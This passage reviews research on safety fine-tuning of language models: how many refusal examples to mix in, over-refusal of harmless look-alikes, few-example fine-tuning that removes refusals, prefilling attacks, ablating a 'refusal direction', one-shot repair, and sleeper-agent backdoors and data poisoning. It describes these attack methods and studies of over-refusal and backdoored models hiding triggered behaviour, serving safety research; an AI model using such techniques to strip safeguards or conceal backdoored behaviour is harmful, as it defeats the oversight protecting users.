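In both studies, the small set was all of the fine-tuning data. They showed that a pretrained model needs few examples to pick up a new way of answering, but they did not show whether those examples would still work when mixed with thousands of others. Developers need to know this because an assistant must also learn to summarise, translate and write code.

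### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues took their 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset with machine-written answers, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They built the safety examples from questions that people had written to provoke bad answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe answer, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. They trained LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion on these mixtures.

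To measure harm, the researchers trained a classifier on human ratings to score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 4, and checked the results with OpenAI's moderation tool. Harm began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and most of the reduction came by 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training examples. All three models showed a similar pattern. The test requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the models, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would resist more skilful users.

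Adding safety examples hardly changed general ability. The smaller LLaMA model answered 77.2% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly when trained without safety examples and 77.1% when trained with 2,000. On a test of physical common sense, its score fell from 79.7% to 79.3%.

The safety examples also made the model over-cautious on a narrower test, XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of the 50 prompts that Bianchi and colleagues tried. They suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

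The wording of the safety examples also mattered. When the researchers kept the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of turning them into instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), the trained model complied with harmful instructions more often. A half-and-half mixture protected about as well as instructions alone. Even the model without safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. What the model learned from the few hundred examples therefore depended partly on the form of the request, not only on its subject. If a safety set leaves out a common form, the model may still comply with harmful requests in that form, however many examples the set has.

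Meta had already run a larger experiment of the same design while developing Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. Its researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or all of about 100,000 safety examples. The smallest nonzero amount was roughly 1,000 safety examples, or 0.1% of the mixture, and the largest was about 100,000, or 10%. As the amount grew, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. The most unsafe answers disappeared gradually, so an amount of safety data that improves the average may still be too small to remove the rare worst answers.

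Over-refusal also increased with the amount of safety data. With all the safety data, Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was much higher on a set of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

### Harm and over-refusal as two curves

In these experiments, the share of harmful requests that the model answers falls steeply over the first few hundred safety examples, then levels off near zero. The share of harmless look-alikes that it refuses keeps rising after that. In the two-parameter model, a look-alike has some of the feature *t*, so each refusal example that raises *w* also pushes the look-alike part of the way towards refusal.

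A developer who sets a limit on each kind of error can read a usable range of doses from the two curves. The harm curve gives the smallest acceptable dose and the over-refusal curve gives the largest. For the data of Bianchi and colleagues, a developer who wanted a substantial reduction in harm and would tolerate over-refusal on up to half of the look-alikes could use about 500 or more examples, but fewer than 2,000. Stricter limits narrow the range. If the smallest acceptable dose exceeds the largest, no amount of that data meets both limits, and the developer has to change the examples.

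The limit on over-refusal should depend on how often users send harmless requests that look harmful. If one request in a hundred is of this kind and the model refuses half of them, it wrongly refuses 0.5% of all requests. That might be acceptable in a general assistant. But nurses and security engineers routinely mention poisons or attacks in their questions, so refusing half of such requests could make a service for them useless.

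Safety and over-refusal also depend on how long a model is trained. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) measured both at different stages of training and found little over-refusal early on, when the models were still fairly unsafe, but more as safety improved. The same work used a different loss function to reach a high level of safety with only 100 harmful prompts in the instruction data, so the minimum number of examples needed also depends on how the model learns from each one.

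### Reasons instead of refusal phrases

Most safety examples begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and some go on to explain why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts. They combined 1,024 Alpaca instructions with 256 of the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues, and rewrote the safe answers in several ways. They trained some models on the stock phrase alone, some on the phrase followed by reasons, and some on the reasons alone. A reasons-only answer might explain that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties, without apologising or declining.

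They also repeated the experiment with larger safety sets. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, show how much the usable range depends on the form of the answer. The harmful requests come from a test called MaliciousInstruct, and the look-alikes come from XSTest. A partial refusal of a look-alike counts as a refusal.

| Safety examples | Stock phrase only: harmful requests answered | Stock phrase only: look-alikes refused | Reasons only: harmful requests answered | Reasons only: look-alikes refused |
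|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2% | 52% | 6% | 29% |
| 512 | 0% | 68% | 4% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 76% | 1% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 30% |

With stock phrases, harm was already close to zero at 256 examples, and adding more mainly increased over-refusal. With reasons alone, harm started slightly higher but kept falling as examples were added, while over-refusal stayed near 30% even with eight times as many. The advantage was smaller in some other models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal with reasons alone rose from 35% to 46% over the same range, although it reached 80% with stock phrases.

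Kim and Kim suggest that an apology makes a model worse at telling a murder from a computer command that "kills" a program because an identical opening is easy to link to a single alarming word. They examined which words in a prompt most affected the beginning of the answer. In the model trained on phrases with reasons, an isolated risky word had the most influence in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts. In the model trained on reasons alone, this happened in none of the 79, and the influential words were relevant to the user's question in 78.

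A further experiment supports this explanation. Kim and Kim added the stock phrase only to training answers whose request contained one chosen word, about 51 examples or 4% of the training data. When the word was "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%. The rate hardly changed for prompts containing "drug", "kill" or "steal", though it also dropped for "money". Opening every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 29% to 56%, so at least part of the problem comes from repeating any fixed opening.

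*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reached a similar result with answers in which the model reflects on whether the request is safe. As the share of safety examples with such reflection was raised from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, over-refusal fell, while safety and general performance stayed about the same.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

Training on harmless look-alikes paired with helpful answers can also widen the usable range. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on two models that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected *jailbreaks*, prompts that use role-play or other tricks to get round a model's refusals, and sampled 64 answers to each. They kept the prompts that drew both safe and harmful answers, then trained each model on its own safe answers to the half that drew harmful ones most often.

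They then repeated the training with a harmless prompt after every harmful one, written with the same elaborate framing as the jailbreaks. The results for the model with 8 billion parameters were as follows:

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,194 harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
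| The same, plus 1,194 harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The look-alikes undid much of the over-refusal and kept most of the protection. But even with one look-alike for each harmful prompt, the model still refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before the extra training. Choosing the harmful prompts at random instead of using the hardest led to more successful jailbreaks (7.9%) but fewer refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts (30.0%).

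In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared training on harmful requests with training on harmless look-alikes. They used 2,400 examples each time, and a Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. After training on harmful requests alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful test prompts on average but refused 56% of harmless ones. With look-alikes alone, it gave unsafe answers to 27% and refused 18%. With half of each, the figures were 4% and 28%. The mixed set also achieved a better overall balance than public safety datasets of 19,000 to 262,000 examples. Li and colleagues had selected their harmful requests to cover many kinds of risk, so the mixture is not the only reason for this.

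Harmless requests that look harmful work because they carry information that ordinary instructions lack. A helpful answer about killing weeds, for example, shows that the word "kill" does not always make a request harmful. However, in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) advise against mixing harmless requests with harmful ones during direct preference optimisation.

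### Larger models and other families

Bianchi and colleagues said they did not know whether the number of safety examples needed would stay constant as models grew. Meta's report on its next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), partly answers this. The models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher ratio of safety data to helpfulness data to be about as safe as those with 70 billion. The larger models were also better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones, which made it easier to limit both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. To help with this, Meta included borderline prompts with helpful answers in the training data.

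Larger models do not reliably over-refuse less, though. When Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 on 256 stock refusals, the 70-billion-parameter version refused 62% of the safe XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the 8-billion version refused 52%. A larger model can learn a subtle distinction more easily, but only if the training data illustrates it, and it may learn a crude rule just as easily.

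A model's family can matter more than its size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained four models that already had some safety training, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Three of them made most of their improvement within the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen model improved at a steady rate. The smaller Llama model became safer than the larger Qwen model after only 1,000 pairs. The researchers found nothing in the companies' published accounts of training that could explain the difference.

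Over-refusal varied even more between models. The larger Llama model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose above 20% at close to 4,000 pairs. The smaller Llama model's rate stayed fairly stable up to about 6,500 pairs but had reached 35% by 50,000, and 70% on a harder set of prompts. The larger Qwen model's rate was still stable at 100,000 pairs. A safe upper limit for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the limit for another.

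### Safety data that makes a model less safe

In the studies so far, adding more safety examples has always either reduced harm or left it unchanged, but this depends on the quality of the examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 per task.

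After this training without any safety data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to an average of 20% of harmful test requests across the seven tasks. Adding random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, reduced that to 7.5%. Adding the same number of random examples from BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, instead raised it to 59%.

One likely reason is that some answers in BeaverTails comply with the harmful request, so a developer who samples from it at random adds harmful examples to the training data. A selection method that first picks out the refusals lowered the unsafe rate with BeaverTails from 59% to 28%. That was still worse than using no safety data at all, so compliant answers are probably not the whole explanation.

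The choice of examples within one dataset could matter as much as the choice of dataset. Selecting the longest answers from Aegis produced an unsafe rate of 54%, compared with 7.5% for random ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' method compares each reference answer with the model's own answer to the same request, and prioritises examples where the reference is much closer to a refusal than the model's answer is. It reduced the rate to 4% with Aegis and 14% with BeaverTails. All of these runs used the same number and fraction of safety examples, but their unsafe rates ranged from 4% to 59%.

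In a separate test with mathematics data, the researchers varied the proportion of safety examples. Adding more examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe. A small amount from Aegis sharply reduced harm, but adding more sometimes increased it again. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the limited range of risks in the chosen examples.

### A few hundred, or three per cent?

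Bianchi and colleagues gave two figures for a useful number of safety examples, 3% of the training set and a few hundred. These are nearly the same in a set of 20,000 instructions, where 3% is 600. In the Olmo Hybrid instruction set, which has 2.15 million examples, 3% would be about 65,000, more than a hundred times the few hundred used in the original experiment.

Neither their study nor Meta's experiment with Llama 2 can show which rule is right, because in both the safety data grew while the general data stayed the same.

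Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, held the number of safety examples fixed and varied the general data. Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on about 291,000 instructions, it still complied with nearly all harmful requests. They had already tried preference training without success. In one attempt, the previous generation of Manacá learned to rank the safe answer above the unsafe one in almost every training pair, but when it had to write its own answers to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them.

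They then did a separate round of fine-tuning on written refusals, mixed with general instructions and helpful answers to harmless requests. An early version with 1,539 refusals and only 200 general instructions refused half of the harmless test prompts, so they ran a controlled comparison. Every mixture had the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and only the amount of general data changed, from 10% to 60% of the total. The numbers of general examples below are calculated from those percentages.

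| General data | General examples | Refusals as a fraction of examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | about 1,200 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | about 1,800 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | about 2,700 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The fraction of refusals in the training data fell by more than half, but protection barely changed. Over-refusal dropped from about a third of the harmless prompts to between 6% and 12%. This would be expected if protection depends mainly on the number of refusals and over-refusal depends on how many other examples balance them.

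The evidence is thin, however. Menezes and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, and the differences in protection amount to one or two prompts out of 16. So does the apparent rise in over-refusal at 60%, which they treat as possibly real. The drop in over-refusal between 10% and 50% is harder to attribute to chance. They later used many more prompts to test a model trained on a similar mixture, with 48% general data. It refused 97% of 218 harmful requests and 9% of 184 harmless ones, which confirms that the mixture works but doesn't confirm the shape of the curve.

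Gupta and colleagues also kept the number of harmful prompts fixed when they added the look-alikes. Halving the fraction this way raised the rate of successful jailbreaks from 2.1% to 5.1%. So extra data can weaken protection even when the number of safety examples stays the same, if it resembles the harmful requests closely enough. In Manacá, where the extra data was general, any such effect was too small to see.

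Two other studies come close to testing the reverse case, in which the fraction stays constant and the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues put their Llama model through a fine-tuning stage that used only a public set of harmful requests with safe answers. Going from 2,400 examples to the full 19,000 lowered the average unsafe rate only from 2.3% to 2.0% and over-refusal from 52% to 49%, so the number had evidently stopped mattering by 2,400. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also used only safety data in their preference training. There, the number mattered a great deal up to about 2,000 pairs, and adding more continued to raise over-refusal in the Llama models long after that.

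Together these results suggest that protection depends more on the number of safety examples than on their percentage, at least in mixtures of a few thousand examples. They do not establish this for the mixtures that developers of large models use. The fraction of refusals in the Manacá comparison varied only about twofold and never fell below a third, whereas safety examples may make up well under 1% of a large instruction set. A direct test would mix the same 500 safety examples with 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 general instructions, repeat the training several times for each mixture, and measure both curves in every run.

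## 2023 to 2026: A few examples undo refusals and a few restore them

The safety examples in the previous section were mixed with thousands of ordinary instructions. Far fewer examples can make a model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests when it is trained on them alone, after the rest of its training. This became a practical concern in 2023, when Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data.

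### Ten harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, going through each set five times. They then gave the models 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received a 5.

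| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The attack on the Llama model took five gradient steps, one for each pass over the data, because all ten examples fitted into one batch.

Repetition can matter as much as the number of examples. Another set of ten examples contained nothing harmful but taught the models to see themselves as unconditionally obedient. After three passes through the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers that received the worst rating to 7% of harmful instructions. This rose to 49% after five passes and 87% after ten. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged these examples.

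Even training on ordinary data weakened refusals somewhat. One pass through Alpaca, the public instruction set from the previous section, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and the Llama model's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made this worse.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also tried adding safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues to the fine-tuning data. This lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate, but no mixture returned it to its level before fine-tuning. With 100 harmful examples in the data, adding 10, 50 or 100 safety examples lowered the rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%. The balance between the two sets matters because both contain answers to harmful requests. In the two-parameter model, *t* is 1 for all of these examples, so the two sets pull *w* in opposite directions. In fine-tuning on Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples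 lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

### The first few words of an answer

One explanation for this fragility is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole harmful answer is

P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but it would still finish one that had already been started. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this *shallow safety alignment* in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

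They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. They also compared its token probabilities with those of its base model, which has only had pretraining. The two differed a lot at the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57%.

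Conversely, the base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining text contains many refusals, and a refusal rarely turns into detailed help halfway through.

Shallow safety would also explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. In the two-parameter model, the size of a gradient step depends on *y* − *p*, the gap between the example's label and the model's predicted probability. A safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so a harmful example produces its largest gradients at the opening tokens, where the model would normally refuse. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two gradient steps, 76% after four and 88% after six.

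The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the loss so that fine-tuning could not easily move the probabilities of the first five tokens, while later tokens remained much freer. With this constraint, training on the harmful examples produced harmful answers to 4.6% of instructions instead of 88.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries normally raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, but with the constraint it reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

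A small amount of data can also make a model's safety training work beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a refusal could begin up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer, and trained the chat model on them alongside ordinary instructions. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer then led the model to continue it in 3% of cases instead of 42%. The retrained model also stayed safer after harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

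Ordinary safety training stays shallow partly because people who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses in its first few words never produces the later tokens that a reward could penalise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, add that the training signal weakens later in the answer. They trained models to suppress tokens that the base model still favoured more than the safety-trained one did. This cut the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer from 90% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 86% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B.

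*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. But *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a method that trains models to reason about safety and whose effect persists through the whole answer to a harmful request. The shallowness therefore seems to come from the usual training methods and may not last.

### A direction for refusal

Another line of research looks at the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction **r** in the space of activations. Scaled to length one, it can be removed from any activation **x**:

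**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **r**) **r**

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) showed that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends on one direction in each model's internal activations. Removing the direction made models that had refused nearly all harmful requests comply with many of them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Neither change required training.

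The effect varied in strength. After a permanent version of the edit, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of requests in a standard test. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without its usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 23% with it.

This direction acts much like *w* in the two-parameter model. If refusal depends largely on one internal quantity, a few gradient steps that shift it will change the answers to all kinds of harmful requests. Ten examples could then affect the answers to many requests they don't cover.

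A single direction does not fully explain refusal, though. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Removing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals in place for some of the other kinds.

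Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If fine-tuning does the same, a repair only has to reconnect refusal to the model's existing recognition of harm.

### One example, ten times

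In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how few examples could restore refusals. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them on a single safety example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal.

They chose the example from 256 candidates covering 11 categories of harm. They wanted training on it to produce a model whose probabilities match those of the original safe model on harmful requests and those of the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. The repair used only one example, but choosing it required the original model and a good deal of other data.

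The training lasted ten epochs, or passes through the data, so a model trained on one example took ten gradient steps on it. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions that each model answered.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

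Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, still answered about one harmful instruction in six, but it had answered nearly one in four before anyone tampered with it. The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples, with final rates of 0.0%, 10.6% and 17.0% in the same order.

Zhang, He and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, lowering its rate from 96.4% to zero. They used ten safety examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten, so the test does not show that one is enough for a commercial model.

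Choosing the safety example carefully helped but was not essential. One Llama 2 model answered 95.2% of harmful instructions. Either of two general refusals cut that rate to zero, and a third cut it to 0.3%. Refusals on specific subjects were less effective but still removed most of the damage, with the rate falling to 16.4% after one about malicious software and 15.2% after one about personal financial advice. Using more safety examples brought little further gain and made the models worse at the task they had been fine-tuned for.

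To explain the result, Zhang, He and colleagues split the gradient from a safety example into separate directions, ordered by strength. The strongest 20, out of several thousand possible directions, accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. This is weak evidence on its own, because each token can add only one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, and a short example has few tokens.

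They had better evidence too. The directions from a single general refusal overlapped with those from all 256 candidates by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving a damaged model's weights along only the top 20 directions returned safety to roughly its original level, though moving them too far made the model start refusing harmless requests. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions about the loss, the number of steps needed depends on how many directions matter, not on the number of parameters. Consistent with this, the repair took no more than ten epochs in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

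The biggest gap in the results concerns over-refusal, because the tests of usefulness did not target harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Stock refusals did the most damage on such requests in Kim and Kim's experiments. The repaired models could still write database queries, solve mathematics problems and summarise dialogues, so they were not refusing everything. One published answer from the repaired Llama 3 ends with "Please follow safety guidelines", nearly the last words of the training example, so the model had evidently learned some of the wording along with the refusal.

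### Fifty examples after five thousand

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues studied the same kind of repair after harmless fine-tuning. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The extra training reduced harmful answers to zero on the same 330 instructions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used. For Llama, the extra training gave little protection against fine-tuning on Alpaca.

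| Safety training | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Plus 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Plus about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |

Most of the damage came from the first 100 examples, and it did not depend on a few unusually bad ones. The released Llama model gave harmful answers to 53% of the instructions even after training on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The training method mattered more than the choice of examples. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the released model's rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

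Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough even after fine-tuning on 5,000.

However, the fine-tuning was harsh and damaged Llama's general abilities as well as its safety. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 50 safety examples restored refusals but almost none of this lost ability. The researchers measured usefulness after the repair only with tests of this type, which are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. A model could therefore do well on them and still refuse harmless requests in conversation.

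Guo and colleagues also tried a repair that required no training. After the 100-example runs, they made the Llama models start every answer with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry". The rate of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000.

### Teaching a refusal or switching it on

A single question about security checks can't teach a model what is wrong with fraud, harassment or malware, so the repaired models must have drawn on something they had already learned. The final rates in *Safety at One Shot* also suggest this: the same training left Llama at 0%, Qwen at 10% and Mistral at 16%, in the order of their original rates. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be less reason to expect each model to end up so close to its original rate.

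It is harder to establish whether the earlier learning came from safety training or pretraining. Guo and colleagues argue that the effect of the apology shows that the results of safety training survived, since a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety. But Qi, Panda and colleagues had found that similar phrases make base models mostly safe, even though those models had no safety training. Pretraining alone could therefore account for much of the effect.

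Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence by translating the activations after each layer into token probabilities, which showed how likely different opening words were at that point in the model. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and later layers, but the signal for compliance words grew earlier and ended up stronger. This suggests that the fine-tuning overrode the refusal without erasing it.

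They then copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is only weak evidence of where in the model the difference between the two arose, because the final layer's activations determine the next token almost directly. Copying them should carry over nearly the whole difference, wherever it arose.

Training a base model on the same single refusal would directly test whether earlier safety training matters. If the model then refused as reliably as the repaired models, pretraining would be enough. Neither of the two repair studies ran this test. Bianchi and colleagues needed several hundred examples to make a LLaMA model without safety training mostly safe, which suggests that earlier safety training helps. But they mixed those examples with ordinary instructions, which could also explain why they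 needed more.

If the small set mainly switches between behaviours the model already has, the number of gradient steps may be a better measure of the amount of training than the number of examples. The step numbers below are calculated from the batch sizes and numbers of passes the researchers reported.

| Final training data | Model | Gradient steps | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
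|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B | 6 | 1.5% | 87.9% |
| 100 Alpaca examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| 1 safety example | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| 10 safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B, plus 256 safety examples | about 10 | 85.7% | 0% |

The number of examples varies a hundredfold but the number of steps only fivefold, though the steps are not equivalent because learning rates and batch sizes also differed. The amount of earlier training matters little in these cases. Developers may have used thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe, but the final stage starts with only the resulting weights, and nothing in it trains the model to keep refusing.

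### Backdoors that survive safety training

A few examples can restore refusals, but safety training does not always remove bad behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained *sleeper agents*, models with a backdoor that made them behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which seeks out prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond safely to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

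In the two-parameter model, safety training on prompts without the trigger does not change *w*, just as other clean data does not. It hardly changes *b* either, because a sleeper agent already gives good answers to those prompts, so *y* − *p* is close to zero. In real networks, continued clean training can weaken some backdoors, but safety training does not reliably remove a behaviour that never appears during that training.

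Zhang, He and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. They also backdoored models, with fine-tuning data meant to make them answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. With the trigger, the Llama model answered 92.7% of harmful instructions. After training on the single safety example, which did not contain the trigger, it answered none.

One difference is that their backdoors were poorly hidden. Even without the trigger, the Llama model answered 12% of harmful instructions, the Mistral model 46% and the Qwen model 58%, so the safety example had a visible fault to correct. The backdoors also worked by overriding refusals the models had already learned, and strengthening those refusals in general could be enough to overcome them.

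The two-parameter model gives a rough idea of how much strengthening this would take. For harmful requests, answer rates of 12.4% without the trigger and 92.7% with it correspond to a *b* of about −2 and a *w* of about 4.5. To push the rate with the trigger below 1%, training would have to lower *b* by about 7. It could do this without changing *w*, which would leave the backdoor in the weights, and later fine-tuning that weakened refusals might bring back its effect. Zhang, He and colleagues did not test for this.

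An earlier experiment shows that training a model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger does not always overcome a backdoor. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 safety examples without one. The model gave the worst-rated answers to 4% of harmful instructions when the trigger was absent and 63% when it was present. Because the safety examples were mixed with the harmful ones, the model learned to use the trigger's absence as a cue to refuse. A developer who tested it only on harmful requests without the trigger would have found it almost as safe as the original.

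## October 2025: Backdoors follow the number of poisoned documents

On 9 October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich, announced the results of the experiment that the percentage-based studies had left out. If a backdoor's success depends on the poisoned fraction of the training data, documents that corrupt a small model should have little effect on one trained on twenty times more text, but if it depends on the number of poisoned documents, they should corrupt both.

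### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that much data, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

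The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it partly because it can be measured in a model that has only had pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, because a model without safety training would comply anyway.

To detect gibberish, the researchers measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of tokens that seem equally likely at each point in a text. It is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

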